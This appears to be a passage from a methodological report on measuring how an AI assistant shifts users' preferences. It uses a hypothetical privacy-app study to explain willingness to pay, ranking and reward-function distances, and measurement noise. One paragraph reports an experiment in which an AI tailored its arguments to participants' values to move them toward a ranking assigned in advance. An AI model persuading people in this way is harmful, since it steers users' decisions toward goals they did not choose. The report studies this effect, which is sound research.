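Economists usually analyse such choices with random utility models, which Croissant (2020), in *mlogit*, a guide to software for estimating them, calls the field's reference approach. In the simplest version, the utility of an app is

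utility = b × privacy + a × price + random error.

Here privacy is 1 if the app deletes chats at once and 0 if it keeps them, and price is in dollars a month. The weight b measures how much privacy adds to the app's appeal. The weight a is negative, because people dislike paying. The random error covers everything else that affects a choice, including inattention. If the errors follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing the private app over a free one without privacy is given by the logit formula:

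probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a × price)).

A computer finds the values of b and a that make the participant's actual choices most probable.

A participant is equally likely to choose either app when b + a × price = 0, so their willingness to pay for privacy is −b/a.

Suppose one user's weights are b = 3 and a = −0.5 at the start of the month, so her willingness to pay is 3 / 0.5 = $6.00. At the end of the month, they are b = 1.8 and a = −0.4, so her willingness to pay is 1.8 / 0.4 = $4.50. It has fallen by 25%, although b has fallen by 40%.

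### Why weights are not comparable

Now suppose that her weights had halved instead, from 3 to 1.5 for privacy and from −0.5 to −0.25 for price. She would still give up $6.00 for privacy, because 1.5 / 0.25 is the same as 3 / 0.5. The smaller privacy weight would mean that her choices had become more random, not that she cared half as much about privacy.

The weights a choice model estimates from two surveys are not directly comparable, because utility has no unit of its own and the model measures every weight relative to the size of the random error. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere brought this scale problem to wide attention. If a person is tired in the second survey and answers more carelessly, the error grows and all her weights shrink together. Practice can make her choices more consistent and her weights larger. Dividing one weight by another removes the problem, because the change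 in scale affects both equally.

The table gives the chance that she chooses the private app at four prices.

| Price of the private app | Start (3, −0.5) | Real shift (1.8, −0.4) | More randomness (1.5, −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| $4 | 73% | 55% | 62% |
| $6 | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| $8 | 27% | 20% | 38% |

If the company tested only a price of $2, it would see her chance of choosing privacy drop from 88% to 73% in both cases, and couldn't tell whether she valued privacy less or was choosing more randomly. At $8, a price she would usually refuse, valuing privacy less would make her even less likely to pay, while choosing more randomly would make her more likely to pay, because randomness pulls every choice towards 50%. Researchers therefore need to ask about a range of prices, including some that most people would refuse.

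The same problem arises when comparing people. Louviere and others have argued that much of the apparent variation in what people want is variation in how randomly they choose. Some newer models are designed to estimate both kinds at once, though critics doubt that choice data alone can fully separate them.

When someone hardly responds to price, a is close to zero, and the ratio −b/a becomes huge or changes sign. A few such people can dominate a group's average, so researchers often estimate weights for the whole group or report the median.

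### The result for the two groups

Suppose the average participant in the assistant group changed by the same amount as this user, and willingness to pay in the control group fell slightly.

| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $6.00 | $4.50 | −$1.50 |
| No assistant | $6.00 | $5.70 | −$0.30 |
| Difference | $0.00 | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |

Participants' willingness to pay for the private mode fell by $1.20 a month, a fifth of its starting value. This helps to settle whether the drop in the ratings was mostly recalibration, as the then-test suggested. Users who had only started to use the rating scale differently would have no reason to pay less for the same private mode. The fall therefore makes it more likely that users came to want privacy less, provided their beliefs about the risks stayed the same.

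### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that used valuations in this way. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with people who kept their accounts active. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

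Afterwards, they valued Facebook less than the control group did. They also used it much less, and this reduction persisted. The two results support each other because the first reflects what people said Facebook was worth to them and the second reflects what they did once nobody was paying them to stay away.

The experiment can't fully show why the valuations fell. A month away may have broken a habit, so that people wanted Facebook less, or it may have changed their beliefs, because life without Facebook was better than they had expected. Economists often estimate how much a free service benefits people by adding up the amounts they would need to be paid to give it up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that, under either explanation, the original total may have overstated the benefit if those amounts fall after a few weeks without the service.

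Even after this fall, according to the World Happiness Report (2026), people who had just had a happier month without Facebook would want a significant amount of money to stay off it for another month. The report attributes this to many people using social media because others do. A person's valuation can therefore change when her friends leave, even if she feels the same about the product itself. The same could happen in the privacy study if participants in the two groups write to one another, because someone may see little point in deleting her messages if all her friends keep theirs.

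### What can distort a price

Willingness to pay depends on what people can afford as well as what they want. Suppose the assistant helps freelancers find more work, and a user's price weight shrinks from −0.5 to −0.4 because she has more money to spare. If her privacy weight stays at 3, her willingness to pay rises from $6.00 to $7.50, although privacy matters to her as much as before. Random assignment accounts for income changes unrelated to the assistant, but not for those the assistant causes. The company can ask about income in both surveys and check whether willingness to pay for unrelated products has also risen. For something that costs a few dollars a month, a modest change in income probably won't matter much.

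A larger difficulty is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues showed this in 1990 with everyday items such as mugs and pens. The World Happiness Report describes an extreme case, a study of social media in which the payment people wanted for quitting a platform was many times what they would spend to keep it. Economists disagree about how much of the gap comes from real attachment to what people already have and how much comes from misunderstanding the experiment.

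Asking users what they would pay for privacy may also differ morally from asking what they would accept to give it up. A user might refuse to pay $6 for the deletion of her chats because she thinks the company has no right to keep them, yet demand $50 for permission to keep them. Neither figure is her "real" valuation, and the gap is a problem for measuring shifts mainly if the question changes between surveys, for instance because the app makes private mode the default halfway through the month. Users would then be giving up privacy they had instead of buying privacy they lacked, so their valuations could jump even if their preferences stayed the same.

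Hypothetical questions are cheaper and often unavoidable, but people may say they would pay more than they really would. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Explaining a careful bidding procedure to participants doesn't remove it. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, participants learned the rules of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and bid up to $15 for the use of a text, but nobody had to pay. The paper therefore treats the bids as hypothetical and notes that weaker incentives may have made the measured effects too small.

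How much overstatement distorts a measured shift depends on its form. If everyone overstates by $1, comparing with the control group cancels it out. If everyone overstates by a quarter, the true starting value is $4.80 rather than $6.00 and the true shift is −$0.96 rather than −$1.20, but the shift is still a fifth of the starting value. The comparison fails if the assistant changes how much people overstate, perhaps by making them less anxious to seem responsible. The company can check for this by making the purchase real for a random subset of participants in each group.

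Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate, can also make a shift look smaller. Burchardi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people bid more when high prices were more likely to come up, even though the best bid was the same. If the privacy study's prices run from $0 to $10, participants may take $5 as a hint. If each participant's answer moves a quarter of the way from her true value towards $5, a true shift of −$1.60 will appear as −$1.20. Using the same prices in every survey prevents the anchor from creating a false shift, but a real shift will still look too small. The company could give random subgroups different price ranges to see how much the range affects their answers.

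Finally, some people refuse to put a price on a moral value. They may reject every offer because they won't pay for what they see as a right, or they may choose privacy at every price on the list. Jack and colleagues note that someone who never switches may have a willingness to pay anywhere up to infinity. If the company leaves these people out, the average can move in the opposite direction from people's preferences. Suppose nine users would pay $6 each for privacy, and a tenth user says no sum could make her go without it. After a month with the assistant, the nine haven't changed, but she would now pay at most $30. The average among users with a price rises from $6.00 to $8.40, even though she has become more willing to trade privacy away.

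The median avoids this problem if the company counts her first answer as higher than any price on the list. But the company should also report how many people refuse to trade at each survey. A user's change from refusing to trade privacy at any price to considering a price may matter more than another user's drop from $6.00 to $4.50.

### Trade-offs without money

Other units avoid some of these problems, and time is the most straightforward. In a discrete choice experiment, the private app could take longer to deliver messages, which adds another weight, c, for each minute of delay per day. Willingness to wait is then −b/c.

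Willingness to wait can also help explain a change in willingness to pay. Suppose c goes from −0.25 to −0.2 while the user's other weights change as before. Her willingness to wait falls from 12 minutes to 9, the same 25% drop as in dollars, which suggests that she wants privacy less. If she would pay only $4.50 but would still wait 12 minutes, the more likely explanation is that money has become more important to her. However, time has its own version of the income effect, since an assistant that saves a user an hour a day may leave her more willing to wait.

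Researchers can measure how much people fear a bad outcome by how much risk of it they will accept. The company could offer a more capable assistant with some chance of leaking a user's chats, and look for the highest chance she would accept. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, she has become more willing to risk a leak. But many people don't distinguish clearly between small probabilities, and some enjoy or hate gambling itself. To correct for this, researchers can measure a person's general attitude to risk with choices between gambles, and her patience with choices between earlier and later payments. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, in *An Adaptive Method of Eliciting Time and Risk Parameters*, developed a method that selects each question based on earlier answers, so that every choice yields as much information as possible, and that allows for mistakes in the answers.

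People who find it offensive to price a value may still be willing to divide money between good causes. The company could give each participant $10 to split between a digital-rights charity and a food bank, then donate the money as they chose. If the assistant group's average gift to digital rights fell from $4 to $3 while the control group's stayed at $4, the shift would be −$1, or −10 percentage points of the budget. Participants' wealth matters less because they aren't spending their own money. Experiments on AI persuaders have used donations as an outcome for similar reasons.

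However, a division of money shows only relative priorities, like the adjusted ratings in the Dutch surveys. Adding a third charity, unrelated to either cause, would show whether the food bank had gained at the expense of both other charities or only the digital rights one. Users might also move money because they came to think one charity was badly run.

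## Distances between rankings and between utility functions

Willingness to pay for a private mode measures how much a user values a single feature. An assistant might also change which apps a user would pick from a list, and a distance between two rankings or two utility functions summarizes that change as one number.

The user whose weights went from 3 for privacy and −0.5 per dollar to 1.8 for privacy and −0.4 per dollar during the month is comparing four messaging apps. Before the month, the utility of app A was 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, and the other figures are calculated the same way.

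| App | Private? | Monthly price | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B | No | Free | 0 | 0 |
| C | Yes | $8 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| D | No | $3 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

Her ranking goes from A, B, C, D to B, A, D, C.

### What a distance must satisfy

Mathematicians call a function d a metric if it meets these conditions for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only if x and y are the same
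- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last condition is the triangle inequality. If a user's ranking moves by 1 in the first month and by 1 in the second, it can't have moved by more than 2 overall. It may have moved by less, because changes in the second month can undo changes in the first.

The first condition is too strict for utility functions. Doubling every utility in the table wouldn't change the user's preferences, so the distance between the original and doubled utilities should be zero. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore recommend a pseudometric, which meets the other conditions but can also be zero for two functions that differ only in ways that don't affect preferences.

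Some distances are also additive, which makes it possible to add up shifts over time. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2019), in *Is the Preference of the Majority Representative?*, define one preference as lying between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The ranking B, A, C, D lies between the user's old and new rankings in this sense. If a distance is additive, the distance from the old ranking to this one plus the distance from this one to the new ranking equals the whole shift.

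### Reversed pairs

The best-known distance between rankings counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Researchers name it after either Maurice Kendall or John Kemeny. Four apps make six pairs. The user has reversed A and B, and also C and D, but orders the other four pairs as before, so the distance is 2, or 2/6 = 0.33 after dividing by the number of pairs. This normalised distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. *How different are we?* (Surana, 2025) interprets it as the probability that the two rankings disagree about a pair of options.

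The shift still has to be compared with a baseline. In the control group, average willingness to pay for privacy fell from $6.00 to $5.70. A person with those valuations would rank the four apps A, B, C, D both times, so her distance is 0. For these apps, the whole 0.33 is therefore a difference from the baseline.

Surana calls the Kemeny distance the only one that meets six reasonable conditions, such as not depending on how researchers label the options. Dezert, Shekhovtsov and Sałabun (2024) disagree in *Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings*, and propose the Frobenius distance as an alternative that also satisfies Kemeny's axioms. For rankings without ties, the normalised Frobenius distance is the square root of the normalised Kemeny distance, here √0.33 = 0.58, so both always give the same answer about which of two shifts is larger. But the Frobenius distance isn't additive,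 so requiring additivity would rule it out. The Kemeny distance is therefore the better choice for a company that wants to add up monthly shifts. It would also help to name the formula, since 0.33 and 0.58 describe the same change.

### Changed choices

The Kemeny distance gives the same weight to both of the user's reversals, although they have different consequences. Because she has reversed A and B, she will now pick B instead of A from the full list. Her reversal of C and D matters only if those are the only two apps on offer.

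*A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) uses the 2020 US presidential election to illustrate the problem. Two Trump supporters who disagreed only about the order of the two minor candidates cast the same vote, while two people who disagreed only about the order of Trump and Biden cast opposite votes. The Kemeny distance is the same for both pairs.

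Nishimura and Ok's alternative, the top-difference measure, looks at every menu (every set of two or more options) and checks whether the person's choice from it has changed:

D = Σ |M(S, before) △ M(S, after)|, summed over all menus S

Here M(S, before) is the set of options in menu S that the person ranked highest before the intervention, and △ denotes the options that belong to one set but not the other. If there are no ties, each M contains one option, so every changed choice adds 2 to the total, one for the old favourite and one for the new.

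Four apps make 11 menus. A and B appear together in four of them, and in each the user's choice changes from A to B:

- A and B
- A, B and C
- A, B and D
- A, B, C and D

Her choice also changes in the menu of C and D. That makes five changed choices, so the distance D is 10. For strict rankings of n options, the largest possible distance is 2(2ⁿ − n − 1), which is 22 for four apps, so the normalised distance is 10/22 = 0.45. If the survey allows ties, the maximum rises to 26 and the normalised distance falls to 0.38.

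Swapping the options in positions k and k + 1 adds 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ to the distance. With four apps, a swap at the top adds 8 and a swap at the bottom adds 2. With ten apps, they add 512 and 2, so the top swap counts 256 times as much. This difference may be too extreme, because the distance weights every possible menu equally, including many that no user will ever see.

*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) generalises the measure by adding weights for menu size and for each option. Counting only two-option menus gives the Kendall distance again. If the app store always shows all four apps, the company could count only the four-option menu. The user's choice from that menu has changed, so her distance would be the largest possible.

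### Gaps between utilities

Rankings ignore how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The obvious way to account for this is to subtract the old utilities from the new ones. The differences are −0.7, 0, −0.4 and 0.3, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.86.

This figure is meaningless, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. If the user's weights had halved only because she was choosing more randomly, the raw distance would have been 0.94, larger than for her real shift. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the raw distance can also be small when every preference is reversed, if all the utilities are close to zero.

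To fix this, researchers first centre each set of utilities by subtracting its average (−0.5 before and −0.7 after):

| App | Before, centred | After, centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.35 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 1.70. The squares of the centred utilities add up to 2.50 before and 1.48 after. Dividing by the square roots of these sums removes the scale and gives the correlation:

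ρ = 1.70 / √(2.50 × 1.48) ≈ 0.88

The Pearson distance converts this into a number from 0 (the same preferences) to 1 (opposite preferences):

√((1 − ρ) / 2) = √(0.12 / 2) ≈ 0.24

If the weights had only halved, the correlation would be 1 and the distance 0, as it should be.

When the options lie along a scale, such as the number of days an app stores chats, researchers can also set the utility of the worst point to 0 and of the best to 1. They can then compare the utility curves from before and after the intervention by the largest gap between them (the Kolmogorov distance) or the area between them (the Kantorovich distance). *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses both to measure how precisely a survey has determined someone's utility function. In the earlier lottery example, the utility of 30-day storage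 rose from 0.6 to 0.8 while the two end points stayed fixed, so the largest gap across the three settings was 0.2. This approach doesn't suit the four apps, because the user's best and worst options both changed.

### EPIC and STARC

AI researchers face a similar problem when they compare reward functions. A reward function scores each step an AI system takes, and researchers train the system to maximize the total score. Researchers who estimate a reward function from people's choices want to know how far it is from those people's actual reward function.

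Gleave and colleagues developed a distance called EPIC for this purpose. The first of its two stages removes potential shaping, which consists of bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a whole journey. For example, a robot might gain 5 points for entering a room and lose 5 for leaving it. This changes the scores of individual steps but not which route is best. Formally, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount applied to later rewards.

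The second stage calculates the Pearson distance between the two cleaned-up reward functions. A single choice among apps has no sequence of steps, so there is no shaping to remove. EPIC's second stage therefore gives the same distance of 0.24 as above when each of the four apps counts equally.

Regret is the amount a system loses, according to one reward function, by following the best plan for another. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret can't exceed the EPIC distance between the two functions multiplied by a factor that depends partly on which of the system's steps researchers used to calculate the distance. But Skalse and colleagues show that this limit may be too loose to be useful, because regret can be large compared with the difference between the best and worst possible results even when the EPIC distance is small.

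Their own family of distances, STARC, comes with a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance also removes differences that average out because of how the environment responds to each action. It then rescales both reward functions and compares them. Suppose a system replaces one plan with another that is at least as good according to the new reward function. Then, judged by the old one,

loss ≤ U × (best result − worst result) × distance.

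For any two reward functions, some replacement of this kind causes a loss of at least L × (best result − worst result) × distance. The constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two reward functions. A large loss is therefore possible when the distance is large, but not when it is small. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all plans in the same order.

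If the old and new reward functions represent a user's preferences before and after the month, the loss is how much worse off she could become, by her old preferences, through swaps she would now accept. The worst such swap between single apps loses her 0.5 units, a quarter of the 2-unit difference between her old favourite and her old last choice. She can lose more if she is offered a lottery with a 5/6 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of D. By her new preferences, the lottery is worth −0.2, the same as A, so she would be willing to swap A for it. By her old preferences, that swap takes her from 0.5 to −0.25, a loss of 0.75. STARC's guarantee covers such lotteries even if nobody would ever offer them.

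Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small simulated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how they rescaled and compared the rewards reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052 in one case.

### Choice probabilities

The logit formula extends to several apps by making the probability of choosing each one proportional to e^utility:

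| App | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 35% |
| B | 31% | 42% |
| C | 11% | 10% |
| D | 7% | 13% |

One way to compare the two columns is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are an app's probabilities before and after, and m is their average, then

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when no option has a positive probability in both. Here it is 0.024. Its square root, which is 0.16 here, is a metric.

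The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats all apps as equally different from one another. The Wasserstein distance accounts for their similarity by measuring the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. Researchers first have to decide how far apart the apps are. If they use the difference in monthly price, the Wasserstein distance is $0.71. If they set the distance between two apps to 1 when only one of them is private and 0 otherwise, it is 0.17, because the chance of choosing a private app falls from 62% to 45%.

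*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses both measures to compare distributions of preference scores in a study of how AI preferences differ from what real users engage with.

The company can calculate these measures from the share of each group that chooses each app, without estimating anyone's utility function. However, group shares can stay the same when individual users switch apps in ways that cancel out. The measures also depend on how random the choices are. If the user's weights had only halved, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would still have been 0.021, almost as large as for her real shift.

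### Loss by the earlier preferences

The numbers so far don't measure how much a shift matters to the person. One way to measure this is to value her new choices by her old preferences. Offered all four apps, she now takes B. Before the month, B was worth 0 to her and A was worth 0.5, so by her old preferences she loses 0.5 units. Dividing by her old price weight of 0.5 per dollar gives a loss of $1.00 a month, which is the difference between the $6 at which she used to value privacy and the $5 she could get it for.

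Her choice from the menu of C and D also costs her $1.00. Her average loss over all 11 menus is 5 × $1.00 / 11, or about $0.45.

This measure is not a distance, because it isn't symmetric. Under her new preferences, she would lose 0.2 units by going back to A, or $0.50 at her new price weight. Using the old preferences as the standard also assumes that they are the right standard. Someone who came to want less privacy after careful thought might say that her old preferences were the mistake. The loss is also zero whenever her choice stays the same, even if she is now much closer to changing it.

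The table compares her real shift with the case in which she only chose more randomly.

| Measure | Real shift | More randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny distance, normalised | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-difference measure, normalised | 0.45 | 0 |
| Raw difference in utilities | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Pearson distance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Wasserstein distance in price | $0.71 | $0.35 |
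| Loss on the full menu, by the old preferences | $1.00 | $0 |

The raw difference is useless here. The company can still use the Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein figures to learn how behaviour has changed, whatever the reason. To say that preferences have changed, it needs one of the measures that are also zero in the last column.

### Dependence on the list of options

All these figures depend on which apps are on the list. The user's willingness to pay for privacy fell from $6.00 to $4.50, so she reverses her ranking of a private app and a non-private one only if the private one costs between $4.50 and $6.00 more. The list shows two reversals only because A costs $5 more than B and C costs $5 more than D.

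If the private apps had cost $2 and $12 instead, her ranking wouldn't have changed. The Kemeny distance would have been 0, and the Pearson distance would have fallen from 0.24 to 0.10. If the list had contained only A and B, both distances would have been 1, their maximum. A company could therefore make the same shift look like no change or a complete reversal by choosing which apps to list. It should fix the list before the study begins, perhaps using the apps with the most users, and show it to everyone in both surveys.

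Surana acknowledges the same limitation. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of sets of steps, but their simulations used far more comparisons than a list of four apps provides. Adding options only partly solves the problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned reward functions on situations unlike those in their training data, where their values may be wrong. Similarly, if the survey asked only about apps costing up to $10, the user's estimated utility for a $50 app is mostly guesswork, and including it could distort the distance.

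### Adding a direction

A distance shows how far a person's preferences have moved, but not in which direction. To measure direction, researchers can choose a reference ranking and check whether people have moved towards it or away from it. For example, someone who puts privacy first and considers price only afterwards would rank the apps A, C, B, D. The user's old ranking orders one pair of apps differently from this reference, and her new ranking orders three pairs differently, so she has moved two pairs further from the privacy-first ranking.

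Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, looked at the direction of ranking changes in an experiment with 240 people. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's own ranking. When the AI framed its arguments to suit the participant's background and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Direction matters because a participant could also reconsider and move away from the AI's ranking. The stock rankings probably reflect beliefs about future returns as well as preferences about risk, so the experiment measures a shift in decisions, not purely in what people want.

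### Errors that add up

Averaging tends to cancel out errors in ratings, which can go in either direction, but not errors in distances, because a distance can't be negative.

Suppose a user's preferences stay the same between two surveys, but in each survey she has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer about any pair of apps. Her two answers about a pair disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The expected Kemeny distance between her surveys is therefore 0.18 rather than 0.

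A control group shows how large this effect is, but subtracting its average distance overcorrects. If a third of the assistant group's pairs have really reversed, the expected distance is (2/3 × 0.18) + (1/3 × 0.82) = 0.39. Subtracting 0.18 leaves 0.21, which is too low because errors also hide some real reversals. In this simple case, dividing 0.21 by 1 − 2 × 0.18 recovers the true value of 0.33. Real error rates vary between pairs, since people make more errors when two options are almost equally attractive.

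The company could instead estimate each group's average weights and calculate one distance from those. Most individual errors would then cancel out, but so would real shifts in opposite directions.

The inflation can be severe. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions for a simulated robot arm, when the true distance was 0. Their estimate for two opposite reward functions was 1.71. They think this happened because summing absolute values makes all noise positive. The estimates still put the reward functions they tested in the expected order, so a noisy distance can be good enough for comparing shifts even when its size is badly wrong.

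### Undecided and inconsistent users

People can't always rank everything. After a month with the assistant, a user who once ranked four apps might no longer be able to say which she prefers in any pair. An extended version of the Kemeny distance counts 2 for each reversed pair and 1 for each pair that only one of the rankings orders. It gives 6 for this change, and also 6 if she merely swaps her second and last choices. Nishimura and Ok object that these changes have very different effects on what she might choose. The top-difference measure gives 8 for the swap and 17 for complete indecision, because she might now choose any app from any menu.

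However, the top-difference measure doesn't distinguish someone who can't decide from someone who doesn't care. A user torn between privacy and price would get the same score as one who finds all the apps equally good. Asking both users to choose again with a dollar off one app can help separate them. The discount should settle the choice for the indifferent user, while the torn user may still be unable to decide.

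Sometimes researchers know only part of a person's full ranking. Dezert and colleagues describe a brute-force method that lists every complete ranking consistent with the known part and calculates a distance for each. If the user says only that B is now her favourite, six rankings are possible. They reverse between one and four pairs from her old ranking, or 2.5 on average. The number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of apps, reaching 362,880 if she names only her favourite of ten, so Dezert and colleagues also propose a faster method that represents the missing information directly.

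A user might also give inconsistent answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No app is then the best of the three, so the top-difference measure doesn't work. Nishimura and Ok allow some violations of transitivity, but not cycles. No utility function can represent a cycle either, so a choice model treats it as random error. Counting reversed pairs still works, and Bhattacharya and Gravel define their distances for all complete preferences, including those with cycles. If cycles become more common in the assistant group, the company should report that separately, because it may mean users have become less sure of what they want.

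### Distances from observed behaviour

Surana, an economist at the University of York, estimates Kemeny distances from people's choices, without asking them for rankings. The method relies on revealed preference, the idea that someone who picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another prefers the first. A few choices reveal only part of a ranking, so Surana calculates the smallest and largest distances consistent with two people's choices. In an invented example with four bundles, the true distance is 0.67, but the choices only narrow it to between 0.17 and 0.83.

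Surana applied the method to 171 single Americans, using eight observations of how each divided their potential income between leisure and spending. On average, the distance between two people's preferences was between 3.7% and 64.2% of the maximum. For at least half the pairs, the lower bound was zero, which means a single ranking could explain both people's choices. For some pairs, the lower bound was as high as 65%, so their preferences must have been very different.

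Surana compares different people, but a company could use the method to compare one person's choices before and after an intervention. The wide bounds suggest that it would miss many shifts. It would detect a shift only when no single ranking could explain both sets of choices. For example, a user might pay $5 for A when B is free, then choose B a month later at the same prices. Even then, the company would need to check that she doesn't switch back the following week, because the method treats a careless choice as a real preference.

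## Separating the intervention's effect from random and natural change

Before attributing a shift to an intervention, researchers need to know how much answers change without one. In the privacy study, the average rating fell by 2 points among people who never used the assistant. Individual ratings changed by much more than that in both groups, because people often answer the same question differently the second time.

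### How much answers change on their own

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day. Participants compared 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

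Although nobody tried to change participants' minds between sessions, the 404 people in the analysis departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone departed independently and at the same rate, 11% to 32% of answers would differ between two surveys.

People were least consistent on pairs where each patient had several advantages over the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered most to them, but their choices alone can't show which.

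Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 US adults the same survey questions two weeks apart. People repeated their answer 79.5% of the time, but guessing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. The participants also played games with real money, such as dividing a sum with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, their second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Guessing the group average for everyone would have been off by 0.28.

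A group's average preference can stay the same while its members' preferences change. *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) studied people who came to a free tax-filing service in Boston. In 2007 and 2008, people made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten received the money from one of their choices. The share of people who chose to wait was almost identical in the two years. But among the 203 people analyzed who took part both times, only 73% of individual choices were the same, and the correlation between the two years was 0.46. Changes in income, employment or family size didn't predict who would choose differently.

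That correlation is a measure of test-retest reliability, which researchers calculate by measuring the same people twice when nothing is thought to have changed. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, which studied measures of risk and uncertainty preference, the usual interval is 7 to 14 days, and a correlation of 0.8 is considered good. Preference experiments rarely reach that level. Chuang and Schechter (2015) reviewed earlier studies in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* and found correlations of 0.13 to 0.55 for risk preferences in samples of at least 100 people, and 0.09 to 0.68 for preferences between sooner and later rewards. They suspect that the true figures are lower, because researchers who find no correlation may never publish.

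In data collected from villages in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010, villagers' answers to survey questions about trust were clearly correlated over the years, but their choices in risk experiments were not.

The largest comparison found a similar pattern. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Reliability, the share of the differences between people's answers that isn't random error, averaged an estimated 0.61 when people described how willing they were to take risks and 0.25 when they made choices in a task. But *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) tested two choice tasks and found high reliability and stability over time, so a well-designed task won't necessarily have low reliability.

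### Why self-reports look more stable than choices

People's judgements of their own earlier views suggest that preferences can be stable. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. About 22 months later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their use of AI had changed far more, as the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

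However, when Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit the statement until it matched their current preferences, 46.8% changed something. Most edits were short, but some people removed a rule or added exceptions to it. Participants were even less consistent when they judged particular models. They talked with four models, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The model they ranked first also received their highest rating only 68.8% of the time, even though they did both in the same session.

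The 92% figure is high partly because agreeing with one's own words is easier than answering again from scratch, and many people like to seem consistent. People can also keep agreeing with a broad statement while their more specific preferences change. For example, someone can still want an AI to be "honest" but change her mind about how blunt it should be.

Bagaïni and colleagues suggest other reasons why self-reports are more reliable than choice tasks. People who rate their general willingness to take risks can draw on memories of many occasions, so unusual occasions matter less, while a task records a few decisions on one day. Tasks may also measure skill with numbers. In Paraguay, Chuang and Schechter offered villagers a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an equal chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The second option can't turn out worse, but 19% of respondents in 2007 and 27%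 in 2009 rejected it even after a second explanation, probably because they hadn't understood it.

A reliable question can still measure the wrong thing. Chuang and Schechter point out that villagers may have given steady answers about trust because they had a firm self-image or felt there was a proper way to answer. An assistant might change what such people choose without changing what they say about themselves. The company should therefore keep a choice task in the privacy study, even though it is noisier, and recruit enough people to average out the noise.

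### The reliable change index

Suppose that the privacy rating has a reliability of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 25 points. If the assistant has no effect at all, the changes in people's ratings will still have a standard deviation of

25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 19.4 points.

The 2 is there because both the first and the second answer contain errors.

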